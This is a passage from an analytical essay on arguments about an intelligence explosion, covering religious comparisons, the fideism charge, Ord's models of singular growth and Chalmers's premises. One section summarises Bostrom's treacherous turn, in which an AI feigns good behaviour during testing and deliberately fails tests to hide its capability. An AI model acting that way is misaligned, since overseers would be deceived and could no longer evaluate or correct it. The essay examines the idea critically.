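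Anyone who concludes from such a history that the idea is false commits the genetic fallacy, which is judging a claim by its origin instead of the reasons for it. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene while dreaming of a snake with its tail in its mouth. Chemists accept the structure because experiments support it, regardless of how Kekulé thought of it.

Members of the online forum LessWrong, many of them friendly to the singularity, made this objection to Stross in a thread called *[LINK] Charlie Stross*. One asked whether all geometers must be vegetarians because Pythagoras was. Another, less sympathetic to transhumanism, liked the history but also thought the article amounted to guilt by association. A more careful reply was that Fyodorov's views would be relevant if modern transhumanists still shared his mistakes. One participant noticed that Stross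 had never said whether he thought transhumanism was wrong, so he may not have committed the fallacy.

Gebru and Torres have started a bigger argument by coining the acronym TESCREAL for seven movements that they regard as a single bundle. Transhumanists look forward to enhanced humans, Extropians to unlimited technological progress, and singularitarians to the singularity itself. Cosmists hope to spread and remake minds across the universe. Rationalists, in this sense, belong to an online community devoted to better reasoning. Effective altruists try to do as much good as possible with the resources they have, and longtermists give great moral weight to the far future. According to Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the pair invented the term while Torres was curating a series on eugenics, subtitled "New Names, Old Ideas", for the magazine.

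Gebru and Torres's 2024 paper appeared in the journal First Monday. DAIR, Gebru's research institute, argues in *The TESCREAL Bundle* that the values behind much of the effort to build human-level AI are rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition. An important link is the biologist Julian Huxley, a prominent eugenicist who promoted the word "transhumanism" in 1957. Gebru and Torres argue that discriminatory attitudes survived along with the ideas, and that talk of safety and of benefiting humanity helps companies avoid accountability.

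Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, calls the seven ideologies a loosely connected group of beliefs and asks whether the label is informative. The looseness is a difficulty because a fault in one ideology need not be a fault in the others. Someone can give to charity on effective altruist principles and think the singularity is nonsense. Globaia, which simplified the paper's TESCREAL scheme for a general audience, warns that not everyone associated with the seven holds all of their views. It adds that many people who work on AI don't realize how close they are to these ideologies.

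The genealogy is most useful on questions of value. If people who hope to improve humanity still hold some of the eugenicists' assumptions about whose lives are worth more, that is a serious reason not to leave the decisions to them. The genealogy is therefore relevant to what an intelligence explosion would mean for humanity and who should control it, but not to whether AI systems can speed up AI research or whether the gains would grow or shrink. These histories also mostly concern a broad movement, whereas Good's argument has a short history of its own, in Turing's lecture and Good's earlier paper. Even if a historian showed that every transhumanist took the hope of immortality from Fyodorov, that would not make Good's reasoning any stronger or weaker.

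The origins of a belief do matter when we cannot check the reasons for it and have to rely on someone's judgement. A stopped clock shows noon whatever the time is, so its reading is not evidence that it is noon or that it isn't. Likewise, a person's belief is evidence for a claim only if they would be more likely to hold it if the claim were true than if it were false. Someone who badly wants the claim to be true may believe it either way.

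The philosopher Diane Proudfoot raises this suspicion in "Software Immortals", a chapter in the collection edited by Eden and colleagues. She draws on terror management theory, psychologists' proposal that people fend off the fear of death by believing in immortality and in powerful beings who keep them safe. This may help explain why so many readers liked Kurzweil's promises. But Proudfoot says in a note that this explanation does not falsify the singularity hypothesis, any more than it falsifies religion. It also does little to explain why other people expect AI to kill everyone. The writer Adam Becker, quoted by Religion News Service, suggests a different motive for them, saying that they serve the same interests as those who predict that AI will solve all our problems. If he is right, people should discount what both groups say on their own authority, but would still have to examine their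 arguments.

A record of failed prophecies is relevant in the same way. Cole-Turner observes that when a generation passes without the expected events, believers tend to revise the details and keep the broader faith. This pattern is a good reason to distrust the next date from the same method. Lindsey's failure is therefore strong evidence against deriving dates from scripture, but hardly any evidence against extrapolating trends in computing, which has its own record of successes and failures.

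### The charge of fideism

Fideism means holding a belief on faith, without rational or empirical support. Selmer Bringsjord, a logician and AI researcher, and his coauthors Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello accused believers in the singularity of fideism in another chapter of the collection by Eden and colleagues. They said that these believers have no adequate grounds for their belief. They did not call the singularity supernatural or claim that it would never happen.

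The chapter concerns events that are weighty, unseen and distant in time, such as the resurrection of Jesus. The singularity belongs in this class, they say, and they define it as the arrival within a century of machines vastly more intelligent than people. They allow only three positions on such an event:

- A rationalist has a valid deductive argument for it, with premises that are each at least probable.
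- An empiricist has perceived the event directly, perhaps adding some deduction.
- A fideist believes in it with little or no evidence. They take this to mean that every argument for it has at least one premise that is no better than evenly balanced.

To grade the premises they borrow a scale from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. Above the evenly balanced midpoint, a proposition can be probable, beyond reasonable doubt, evident or certain. Their argument then goes as follows:

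1. The main case for the singularity is Good's argument as Chalmers restated it. There will be human-level AI; human-level AI will lead to AI above the human level; and that will lead to superintelligence. The reasoning is valid, so everything depends on the premises.
2. The first premise is not certain, because one can suppose without contradiction that human minds compute things that no ordinary computer can.
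3. It is not beyond reasonable doubt either, because people who hold this view of the mind might be right.
4. It is not evident, because nothing we perceive suggests that human-level AI is coming.
5. The premises are not even probable, because AI has made poor progress and nobody has explained what superhuman intelligence would consist in.
6. So neither the rationalist nor the empiricist standard supports the belief, and only fideism is left.

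"Not beyond reasonable doubt" does not follow from "not certain." The chapter explains the first phrase using murder trials. It is logically possible that a defendant has an unknown identical twin, but a jury needs some evidence of a twin before it acquits. Similarly, the chapter needs positive evidence that minds outdo computers, for which it refers readers to earlier work by the same authors. Michael Anissimov, who replied to the chapter, thought the science was against this view, since most cognitive scientists treat intelligence as a collection of procedures that a computer could run.

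The evidence about progress is out of date. In 2012, "Belief in the Singularity Is Fideistic" said that a sharp toddler could converse far better than any machine, and that no machine could turn a mathematical description of a function into a program as well as a mediocre novice. The paper admitted that this was not "much of an argument", and Vinge replied at the time that the programming task sounded feasible with existing computers. Machines now converse fluently and write a great deal of working software, so these examples count in favour of the first premise.

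Their demand for an account of superhuman intelligence is harder to dismiss. Vinge offered a minimal one, a machine that can converse as well as a person but runs much faster. The authors had already rejected speed as an answer. They pointed out that we know a procedure for playing perfect chess, and said they would not be much impressed by aliens whose only advantage was hardware fast enough to carry it out. This may be a fair view of what counts as intelligence, but it is less relevant to an intelligence explosion. Whatever we called it, a machine that did a year of good research in a day would greatly speed up AI development.

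The list of three positions is also a poor fit for forecasts. Nobody can perceive a future event, so every forecaster fails the empiricist test. Vinge objected that pure rationalism is of little use outside mathematics, and that people who plan for the future consider several scenarios and watch for symptoms and benchmarks. One can restate that kind of evidence as a deduction with a probable premise, but then all the difficulty is in judging the probability. The rationalist test is also too easy in one respect, because a person could pass it and still believe something that is probably false. Suppose the first premise has a 70 per cent chance of being true, and each later stage has a 70 per cent chance of following from the one before. All three premises count as probable, but the chance of reaching superintelligence this way is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 per cent.

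But even if the criticisms of every premise were correct, believers would have a bad argument, which is different from having faith. As a commenter in *[LINK] Charlie Stross* points out, fideists think they need no evidence, whereas most people who expect a singularity think they need evidence and have it, so at worst they are mistaken.

The definition of fideism changed as the chapter developed, which partly hides the problem. Bringsjord and Bringsjord's 2011 abstract, *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, described fideism as the view that one ought to believe with no evidence, or even because of hard evidence to the contrary. The published version softened this to "little or no evidence" and added the clause about weak premises. By the later standard, a detective who accuses the wrong man because of a shaky clue is a fideist, though "mistaken" would be more accurate. Chalmers also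 wrote out his premises so that opponents could attack them, which would be unusual for someone arguing from faith.

The chapter also makes it harder to use "religious" as a synonym for "irrational". It notes that Descartes and Leibniz, both Christians, regarded fideism as little more than wishful thinking. *Technological Singularity as Religious Ideology* (Cannon, 2011) makes a similar point. Cannon, then president of the Mormon Transhumanist Association, described himself as religious, rejected blind faith, and objected to a writer who equated religion with blind faith. So even if belief in the singularity were a religion, critics would still have to show that its believers lacked evidence.

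### Proudfoot on software immortals

Proudfoot's charge of faith is narrower and therefore stronger. She directs it at what she calls techno-supernaturalism, the expectation that people will live on as software and that machines will resurrect the dead. She names Kurzweil, Moravec, Bostrom and the physicist Frank Tipler. She grants Kurzweil's predictions about technology for the sake of argument, but says they would still not justify his forecast of immortality, because he also needs a theory of what it takes for a person to survive.

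Kurzweil's theory is that a person is a pattern of information, so anyone who preserves the pattern preserves the person. This leads to a contradiction if someone makes two copies of a person, say Anna. If Anna is the same person as copy B and the same person as copy C, then B and C must be the same person, but they are two people who could sit in different rooms. Proudfoot considers using fuzzy logic to avoid the contradiction, so that it might be half true that Anna is B and half true that Anna is C. Someone would then have to explain what it means to be half identical to a person, and whether half surviving is good enough.

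Kurzweil concedes that a copy made during his lifetime would not be him, but he says that his personal philosophy is still based on patterns "despite these dilemmas". Proudfoot says he believes something he perceives to be false, which is how Voltaire described faith. She is perhaps a little hard on him. People often keep a theory that faces an unsolved puzzle when they have other reasons for it, and Kurzweil and Moravec do have one. They argue from the fact that we survive the gradual replacement of our bodies' atoms. But she is right that he has admitted a serious objection and not answered it.

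Proudfoot also objects to promises of things that nobody can describe. Bostrom wrote that posthumans would feel "surpassing bliss" and then explained that these words are inadequate because the feeling is far beyond human ones. Proudfoot compares this with the medieval rabbi Maimonides, who said that no one on earth can comprehend the bliss of the world to come. Readers cannot weigh evidence for a state that the writer is unable to describe.

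None of this affects Good's argument, which could succeed even if uploading were impossible. In his reply to Proudfoot, Francis Heylighen agreed that the technological afterlife closely parallels the religious one and thought the religious version had inspired it. But he accused her of "analytic nitpicking" over distinctions that scientists do not need.

### When no observation could count against a claim

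John Danaher, a lecturer in law who also writes philosophy, finds a different parallel with religion, in how people defend a belief, in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*. He says he is sympathetic to worries about AI, and he distinguishes his argument from jokes about the Rapture and from the charge of fideism. His argument addresses a single move in the reasoning of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014).

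Sceptical theists defend belief in God against a familiar argument from suffering. Suppose a deer burns to death in a forest fire that no one sees. According to the argument, its pain seems to serve no purpose, so it probably serves none, and a good and all-powerful God would not have allowed it. Sceptical theists reply that we know too little to get from "seems to serve no purpose" to "probably serves none", since God may have reasons we can't understand.

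Bostrom makes a similar reply to people who propose to test an AI in a closed environment and release it only if it behaves well. An AI with hostile aims might realise that people were testing it, and cooperate until it was too strong to stop. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn. The AI might even fail some tests on purpose to hide how capable it was. Good behaviour during testing therefore does not establish that an AI is safe.

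Danaher thinks the drawbacks of both replies can outweigh their benefits. Critics of sceptical theism say that it leads to moral paralysis: a believer who finds a child bleeding in the woods cannot tell whether rescuing the child would prevent some greater good. In Bostrom's case, if a machine can hide its intelligence, a self-driving car already on the road might be doing so and waiting to act. Danaher offers two opposite conclusions. Either an idea with such absurd consequences needs revision, or a superintelligence really would have options that look outlandish to us and we should be even more cautious than we thought. He uses this conflict to argue that the debate needs a standard for how plausible a scenario must be before anyone takes it seriously.

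A simple probability example helps separate the sound part of Bostrom's point from the part that worries Danaher. Suppose a safe AI always passes a certain test and a dangerous one passes half the time. A pass doubles the odds that the AI is safe. If the dangerous AI understands the test and always passes too, a pass leaves the odds unchanged. Bostrom can reasonably say that a pass is uninformative for a particular test and a sufficiently cunning AI. Someone who said the same about every possible observation could never revise their estimate of the danger in light of evidence, or learn that one AI was safer than another.

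Bostrom comes close to this at times, but he allows that there may be a brief moment after an AI first thinks of deceiving people and before it hides the thought. Engineers can also study an AI in ways that no one can study God, by copying it, taking it apart and comparing how it behaves in different conditions. Weaker systems may also attempt deception before they are good at it. In any case, the treacherous turn concerns whether a superintelligence would be safe, so a person could reject it completely and still expect an intelligence explosion.

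### A test for believers and sceptics

The part of the comparison with religion worth keeping is a set of questions about how someone holds and defends a claim. These questions can be asked without mentioning religion, and a confident sceptic can answer them as badly as a believer.

| Question | A believer who fails | A sceptic who fails |
|---|---|---|
| What would lower your confidence? | Treats every sign that an AI is safe as possible deceit | Calls each new ability trivial once a machine has it |
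| What exactly are you claiming? | Promises a bliss that no human can imagine | Says machines will never "really" think, but not what would count |
| Can a stranger check your reasons? | Appeals to the destiny of the universe | Says that everyone knows the idea is wrong |
| What do you do when a reason fails? | Moves the date and keeps the same certainty | Finds a new objection and keeps the same certainty |

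Some real sceptics resemble those in the table. Zorpette's "we all know it's wrong" is one example. Vinge complained that people call milestones trivial only after machines have reached them. Bringsjord and his co-authors went further and did it in advance, expecting that computers would soon be able to coordinate every vehicle on the planet and saying that such machines would be "just fast processors". Sceptics' motives can be suspect too. Anissimov suggested that some people start from a feeling that humans are special and look for arguments afterwards. This is speculation about where a belief came from, and it deserves the same limited weight as speculation about Kurzweil's fear of death.

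Good's own argument does fairly well, except that it leaves unclear what would lower a believer's confidence. Without a date or a minimum size for the gains, a defender could always say that the explosion is still to come. A defender who adds those details makes it possible to show that the claim is wrong, and so has a good answer to the charge that it rests on faith.

Sceptics who relied on the state of AI in 2012 face the same question. It was reasonable then to cite machines' poor conversation and programming as evidence against the prospect of human-level AI. Machines have since improved at both, so anyone who made that argument should now think human-level AI more likely than they did before. If they are just as doubtful, those failures were never their real reason, and they should say what it is.

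## What must a claim about an intelligence explosion specify?

Good left out five things a reader needs to test his argument: which quantity grows, what scale to measure it on, what shape its growth takes, how long each round of improvement lasts, and where the pattern breaks down. Some members of the AAAI panel asked for a sharper definition in 2009, and in August 2026 Ord supplied much of the mathematics for one. He focused on the most explosive kinds of growth and found that the usual models don't distinguish between two very different kinds.

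### The shape of growth

Let A be some measure of an AI system's ability, and dA/dt the speed at which A rises. In the simplest feedback loop, speed is proportional to ability:

dA/dt = kA

Here k is a constant, and A grows exponentially, like money earning compound interest. Economists usually allow for stronger or weaker feedback by raising A to a power p, so that dA/dt = kAᵖ. When p is below 1, A grows more slowly than an exponential. When p is above 1, A follows a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. (In models of automated research p is 1 + λ − β, where λ measures the returns to research effort and β how quickly ideas get harder to find.)

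These power laws leave no room between an exponential and a curve that goes to infinity. Ord wanted to know whether that gap was real or came from the choice of formula, so he replaced the power with a general rule:

dA/dt = f(A)

The function f can take any form as long as it stays above zero. Growth is super-exponential, meaning that it eventually overtakes every exponential, if f(A)/A rises without limit. It is singular, meaning that A reaches infinity at a finite date, if the whole climb takes a finite time. A small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the condition for singular growth is that these times add up to something finite:

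∫ (1/f(A)) dA, from the starting level A₀ to infinity, is finite

Timing the doublings makes this easier to understand. The table starts each rule at A = 2 and uses natural logarithms.

| f(A) | Time taken by successive doublings | Time to reach infinity | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.69, 0.69, 0.69, 0.69 … | Infinite | Exponential |
| A log A | 0.69, 0.41, 0.29, 0.22 … | Infinite | Super-exponential, not singular |
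| A² | 0.25, 0.125, 0.063, 0.031 … | 0.5 | Singular |

The middle row is Ord's counterexample. The nth doubling takes roughly 1/n of a unit of time, so the doublings keep getting shorter and A outgrows every exponential. But the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … eventually passes any number, so A is finite at every date.

Only a narrow range of formulas behaves like this, and Ord says he would treat it as little more than a footnote if there were no other route to the same kind of growth. But he thinks A log A could arise naturally. Suppose A is the number of AI systems doing research, and each one contributes a little more when it has more colleagues to learn from. If that bonus rises with the logarithm of A, total progress follows A log A.

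Kurzweil had already preferred this formula in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec, which Ord cites, because it avoided the vertical asymptote. He could not see how a finite world would yield infinite knowledge. Although he did more than any other writer to make the singularity famous, he doubted that there would be one in the mathematical sense. People now use "Singularity" for the outcome of any rapid take-off, even when the growth is only exponential, as Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on the path from human-level AI to superintelligence.

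### What a few months of data can show

Suppose that a key measure of AI ability, A, grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. Ord points out that if the pattern continued, A would grow as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. This growth is super-exponential, but A is finite for every t. A reader of the economists' models might instead expect A to become infinite in finite time, because every rising growth rate has that result in those models.

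His formula treats the percentages as a rate that climbs continuously, which makes A about 1,300 times its starting value after one year. If A instead grew by exactly 10% in the first month, 20% in the second and so on, it would be about 310 times its starting value after one year and about 81 million times after two. Neither version has an asymptote, but growth this fast would still be alarming to live through.

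Singular growth can also look slower at first. The table below compares a growth rate that rises by ten percentage points a month with one that follows a hyperbola.

| Months elapsed | Steadily rising rate | Hyperbolic rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 20% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 30% | 16.7% |
| 3 | 40% | 25% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 60% | Infinite |

After four months, the steadily rising process has multiplied A by about 3.3 and the hyperbolic one by only 2.2. An observer who had to use the first three readings to guess which process is singular would probably guess wrong.

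More readings would help to tell these two curves apart, but only if we assume that each keeps to its formula. Ord warns that growth over a finite period can neither confirm nor rule out singular growth unless we make strong assumptions about the form of f. The integral runs to infinity, so slow growth over the measured range can give way to much faster growth later, and the reverse is just as possible. He would still count it as limited evidence for an explosion if a 1% rise in ability raised the speed of progress by more than 1%.

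This puts him at odds with Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), who use the same kind of integral in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* but are more hopeful about testing it. They propose that laboratories log their benchmark scores and resources and calculate how steeply the speed of improvement rises with ability. If the speed rises more than proportionally, a runaway is possible; if not, they say, it is impossible. That is right as long as the measured slope holds at every higher level of ability, which nobody can observe. Their other way of excluding a runaway is more convincing. They calculate ceilings on improvement from a facility's power supply, cooling and data bandwidth, which apply however clever the software becomes, at least until someone builds a bigger facility.

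### How long each round takes

In the equations so far, every gain in ability speeds up research immediately. Actual AI development happens in rounds, in which engineers train a model, use it for research, and build the results into the next model. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time, borrowing the term from the study of epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

The series of shrinking doublings that Chalmers took from Yudkowsky shows what a falling generation time can do. Each doubling of computing speed halves the time that the next one takes:

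2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Ord credits this model to the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, who had the idea first but worked it out differently. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) started with computing costs halving every four years. He reasoned that they would halve in two years once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones. In the first of his two equations, the research community grows with the money spent on machines and the computing power each dollar buys. In the second, computing power per dollar improves at a rate proportional to the size of the community.

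Together they make the community's speed of growth depend on the square of its size, as in the A² row of the first table, so its size reaches infinity at a finite date. Under his central assumptions, that date comes about 11 years after $100 million can buy 10,000 machines, each with the computing power of a human brain.

If no round in the halving series can take less than three months, the first four doublings still take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, but the fifth also takes three. At month 48, when the original series reaches infinity, computing speed has doubled five times and is 32 times its starting value. From then on it doubles four times a year, which is very steep but still exponential growth.

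Any minimum length for a round, however short, prevents growth from becoming infinite by a given date, because only a finite number of rounds can finish before then and each adds a finite amount. This holds however quickly the gains grow. Take the rule dA/dt = A², with A starting at 1 and time in years. If the feedback is continuous, A becomes infinite at the end of the first year. If the rule instead applies once a year, adding A² to A each time, A is 2 at the end of the first year, then 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 at the end of the next four, and it remains finite in every later year.

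Ord proves that growth in rounds leads to a singularity if and only if the durations of the rounds add up to a finite time and the gains in A add up to infinity. If the nth round takes 1/n of a year, there is no singularity even when each round multiplies A by 2 to the power A, because the durations add up to infinity. If the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 of a year, which is only slightly shorter, there is a singularity even when the nth round adds only 1/n to A.

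Forecasters more often quote doubling times, which can mislead. In the yearly example above, A doubles in the first round, triples in the second, and grows 1,807-fold in the fifth, so its doubling time falls from twelve months to about one. Someone watching only the doubling time shrink towards zero might expect a singularity, although every round still takes a year.

Ord's examples of generation times range from decades, for developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making method, to months, for finding a better way to train a model from scratch, to seconds, for changing the software that surrounds a finished model. The fastest loops affect only a small part of what makes a system good at research, so he expects them to run out of improvements unless the slower loops also advance. He thinks it very unlikely that the generation time can get arbitrarily close to zero, and suggests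 that requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times may be good policy.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches a compatible result with a different model, in which each gain in ability feeds back into research after a delay. Adding researchers and computers speeds up the feedback at first, but the delay eventually limits how fast it can go. If each gain can at most double in a six-month development cycle, it can at most quadruple in a year, however much the laboratory spends.

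None of this means the process would be slow or safe. Ord gives the example of AI that only speeds up research by a constant factor of ten. The curve of progress keeps the same shape, but society has to absorb a decade of progress every year.

### The scale of measurement

Chess players have Elo ratings, which go up by 400 points for every tenfold improvement in the odds of beating a given opponent. If a program gains 100 points a year, its rating grows linearly, but its odds of beating an opponent of fixed strength grow exponentially, by about 78% a year. Ord complains that researchers report linear progress in chess without noticing that they could equally have called it exponential.

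In *The AI Cargo Cult*, an essay for WIRED, Kelly (2017) asked Kurzweil for evidence that AI was improving exponentially. Kurzweil replied that AI advances by levels, and that each new level takes an exponential improvement in computation and in the complexity of the algorithms. Kelly thought this was almost the opposite of an explosion. Both descriptions can be true of the same progress, since the number of levels rises steadily while the computing power behind them multiplies, so the two men disagreed about which scale to call "intelligence".

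Anyone who calls growth super-exponential has to name the scale, because taking a logarithm, as the Elo scale does, can turn super-exponential growth into much slower growth. Ord's e^(0.05t²), for example, becomes the quadratic 0.05t². Singular growth stays singular on a logarithmic scale, because if a quantity goes to infinity at some date, its logarithm does so on the same date.

Other changes of scale can create or remove a singularity. Engineers often measure a machine by the average time between failures. A system that fails once in 10 tasks, then once in 100, then once in 1,000 improves tenfold each time on this measure, while its reliability rises from 90% to 99% to 99.9%. When it stops failing altogether, the time between failures becomes infinite and reliability reaches 100%, though nothing physically impossible has happened.

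Ord thinks this applies to the time horizon reported by the evaluation group METR, one of the most widely quoted measures of AI progress. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test. The system might still lack other abilities, such as learning continually from experience, and another system might do the same tasks with far less computing power.

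Hutter (2012) shows in *Can Intelligence Explode?* how easy it is to construct a singularity. In his example, a chess program's intelligence I is measured from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect play, and rises steadily until it reaches 1. If we measure the program by 1/(1 − I) instead, its score goes to infinity as it approaches perfect play. Hutter calls this a mathematical singularity but probably not a real intelligence explosion. The point applies beyond chess because he and Shane Legg had earlier proposed a general measure of intelligence, an agent's average performance over all computable tasks, that also cannot exceed 1.

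Even if the scale is bounded, the growth could still be harmful. Hutter adds that near the top, a tiny advantage might decide which agent survives, much as a split second decides a race. Anyone drawing conclusions about power or danger has to connect the scale to real-world outcomes.

### Is there a single quantity at all?

Some critics think no choice of scale will help, because intelligence is not one thing. According to *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Kurzweil and Bostrom seem to assume that intelligence has one dimension, so any set of agents can be ranked by it, though neither discusses intelligence at length. Kelly rejects this assumption, arguing that nobody has found a way to rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence, and that a squirrel can remember where it hid several thousand acorns, which no human could do. He concludes that "smarter than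 humans" is a meaningless concept.

Kelly's examples show only that we can't rank a squirrel against a person without deciding how much weight to give memory for acorns. But if a machine beats people at every task on a list, it outranks them on that list whatever weight each task gets. Good defined his machine in roughly this way, as one that surpasses people in every intellectual activity. Kelly predicts that no single entity will do everything better than we do, because engineers have to trade one strength against another. He may be right, but his prediction makes sense only if "better at everything" means something.

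His claim about growth has a similar problem. He reports that AI experts told him there was no metric for intelligence, but then writes that AI is "clearly not increasing exponentially now", which he could not know without a metric. He adds that this holds however one measures intelligence. That claim could at least be checked, and METR's time horizon has since grown exponentially or faster.

One can also reject the single scale and still expect an explosion. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that intelligence has many dimensions and comes from interaction, and that even "human scale" is unclear because people owe so much of their ability to language and institutions. They expect growth to come from societies of people and AI agents, and say that in a very real sense the explosion is already here. Their version needs a measure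 as much as Good's does, because without one it is hard to tell whether a society's intelligence is exploding or the society is just getting more complicated.

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) doubt that even humans are truly general. They would replace the goal of human-level generality with the ability to learn to outperform people at any important task people can do. This goal is an improvement if someone lists the important tasks and specifies how quickly the system must learn them.

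The best reply to these critics is to replace the claim that intelligence as a whole will explode with a narrower claim about something measurable. Tom Davidson and colleagues did this in a 2026 model that Ord discusses. The model assumes AI that can already do research as well as a person, and tracks how much of that research a given amount of computing power provides. If efficiency doubles, the same computers do twice as much research. Ord says this is strictly a model of an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent, but he says nobody using this approach has yet modelled an explosion of intelligence itself.

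Burtsev measures how far the minimum cost of doing a set of tasks has fallen, holding fixed the tasks, the standard that the work must meet and the prices of the resources. He takes logarithms, so a fall from $1,000 to $100 counts the same as one from $100 to $10. He says that this is not a universal measure of intelligence. It can't be applied to an octopus, for example, but it only needs to compare AI systems.

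A measure of ability must be chosen carefully because it can limit which kinds of singularity are possible. Jafari and colleagues fix their benchmarks, weights and prompts in advance, and score a system by how close its error rates come to the lowest possible. If they have those lowest rates right, a system that reaches them can score no higher, so ability on this scale can never become infinite. Yet most of the paper is about when it would. Their definition of a singularity also covers the case where the speed of improvement becomes infinite at a finite level of ability, and only that case is possible on their scale.

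A narrower claim is easier to test but supports fewer conclusions. Ord points out that even unlimited computing power might not produce a system that excels at work with no clear way to score the results, because much recent progress has come from training on problems with checkable answers. Someone who argues from a claim about efficiency to one about superintelligence has to explain how the first leads to the second.

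Genewein and colleagues at least describe what an intelligence explosion would lead to. They set the minimum for superintelligence at a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years, and does so in perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts are limited to 2010 technology, so the threshold doesn't rise as tools improve, and the experts can't win by building a superintelligence first. A test on that scale would be highly impractical, but the definition lets people who disagree about whether superintelligence will exist mean the same thing by the term.

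### Where the model stops applying

Exponential growth in nature is usually the early part of an S-shaped curve. Genewein and colleagues expect the same of faster kinds of growth, but say nobody knows when the slowdown would begin in AI research. A model can still be good if it eventually fails, and Ord takes its defenders to mean only that it fits some substantial part of the curve better than equally simple alternatives. They should then say which part. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview from the same month as his paper, Ord lists extrapolating trends with no clear finish line among the mistakes he sees most often.

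Kurzweil gave an endpoint in the epilogue to *The Singularity Is Near*, where he put the universe's capacity to support intelligence at about 10⁹⁰ calculations per second. This limit is finite, so he can't fairly be accused of predicting infinity, but it is not much use for forecasting because so many other limits could apply first. Ord lists several, including the best that silicon chips can do, the best neural networks can do, and a lack of training data in some fields. An explosion might end at any of these, far below perfect reasoning, and two explosions need not end at the same level.

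The kind of limit also affects the shape of the curve. A ceiling on ability flattens it, while a floor on the generation time turns super-exponential growth into a steep exponential if each round multiplies ability by the same factor. Ord finds it plausible that both would happen in turn. In this scenario, human researchers first produce ordinary exponential progress. AI then takes over more of the work and shortens the rounds, so the growth rate climbs. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, progress becomes exponential at machine speed, then levels off as the improvements run out. On this account, a forecaster who sees the growth rate stop rising should not conclude that the explosion is over, since the largest gains may come afterwards.

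Sceptics need to be equally specific. Kelly asks what evidence there is that human intelligence is not the limit. For chess, that evidence already existed when he wrote, since computers had beaten the world champion twenty years earlier. A sceptic who expects a plateau at the human level therefore needs to say which abilities will plateau and what limit would cause it.

Solomonoff came closer to a complete claim in 1985 than many later writers have. He measured the capacity of the computer science community in multiples of its human size, and his equations gave the shape of its growth. He also said how far to trust the equations. He wrote that infinities in science usually indicate "a breakdown of the validity of the equations", so he predicted only that capacity would grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years. He left out a minimum time for designing and building each new generation of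 machines. Any such minimum would remove the infinity from his model.

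## Do the philosophical arguments support their premises?

A claim that specifies its quantity, scale and limits still needs reasons to support it. In 2010, Chalmers presented the case for an intelligence explosion as a short deductive argument and defended each premise. The debate that followed made progress on whether human-level AI is possible, but much less on whether each generation of AI would bring gains as large as the last, because that depends on facts about research that philosophical argument alone can't establish.

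### From brains to human-level AI

Chalmers argued as follows:

1. There will be human-level AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. If there is human-level AI, there will soon after be AI more intelligent than any human, absent defeaters.
3. If there is AI more intelligent than any human, there will soon after be superintelligence, absent defeaters.
4. So there will be superintelligence before too long, absent defeaters.

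"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Defeaters are obstacles such as a nuclear war or a decision not to proceed.

Chalmers supported the prediction of human-level AI mainly with an argument from brain emulation. He argued that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and that such a simulation would be human-level AI. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose deny that any ordinary computer could do what human minds do. Chalmers replied that an artificial system need not be an ordinary computer, and engineers could use whatever physical processes the brain uses. John Searle and Ned Block hold that a perfect simulation might still lack understanding or consciousness. Chalmers set this objection aside by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour, since a machine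 with superintelligent outputs would change the world whether or not it understood them. Others think something non-physical drives the brain. Chalmers has some sympathy for dualism about consciousness, but he saw little evidence for a form that would stop engineers from reproducing the brain's behaviour.

Chalmers's other argument, the one Brown remembered from the 2009 talk, is that people should be able to match what blind evolution achieved. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom found a weakness in it, which Chalmers discussed in his 2012 reply to commentators. Even if intelligent life evolved on only one planet in a billion galaxies, its inhabitants would still find that evolution had produced them, so our own existence is poor evidence that intelligence evolves easily. Octopuses are better evidence, because their intelligence evolved separately from ours and we would be here to ask the question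 even if they had never evolved. Chalmers was fairly sympathetic to the idea that intelligence evolves easily, but because of these doubts he gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role.

Since then, the systems closest to human ability have come from machine learning, one of the possible routes Chalmers had listed, and not from simulated brains. Their abilities are now better evidence for the premise than either of his arguments. The arguments are still useful against someone who thinks human-level AI is impossible in principle.

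Chalmers's step from human-level AI to AI more intelligent than any human assumes that the method used to build the human-level AI is extendible, meaning that people can easily improve it to make more intelligent systems. Some methods are not extendible. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but, as he points out, getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. A more accurate simulation of a brain would not be more intelligent either. Learning algorithms usually have room for improvement, and engineers can also train them for longer. Someone who rejects this step has to suppose that human intelligence is at or near a peak, or that our ability to build minds stops at exactly our own level, and either would be quite a coincidence. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that no method is extendible without limit. Chalmers answered, correctly, that a small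 extension is enough, because this step only has to reach just beyond the best human.

### The proportionality thesis

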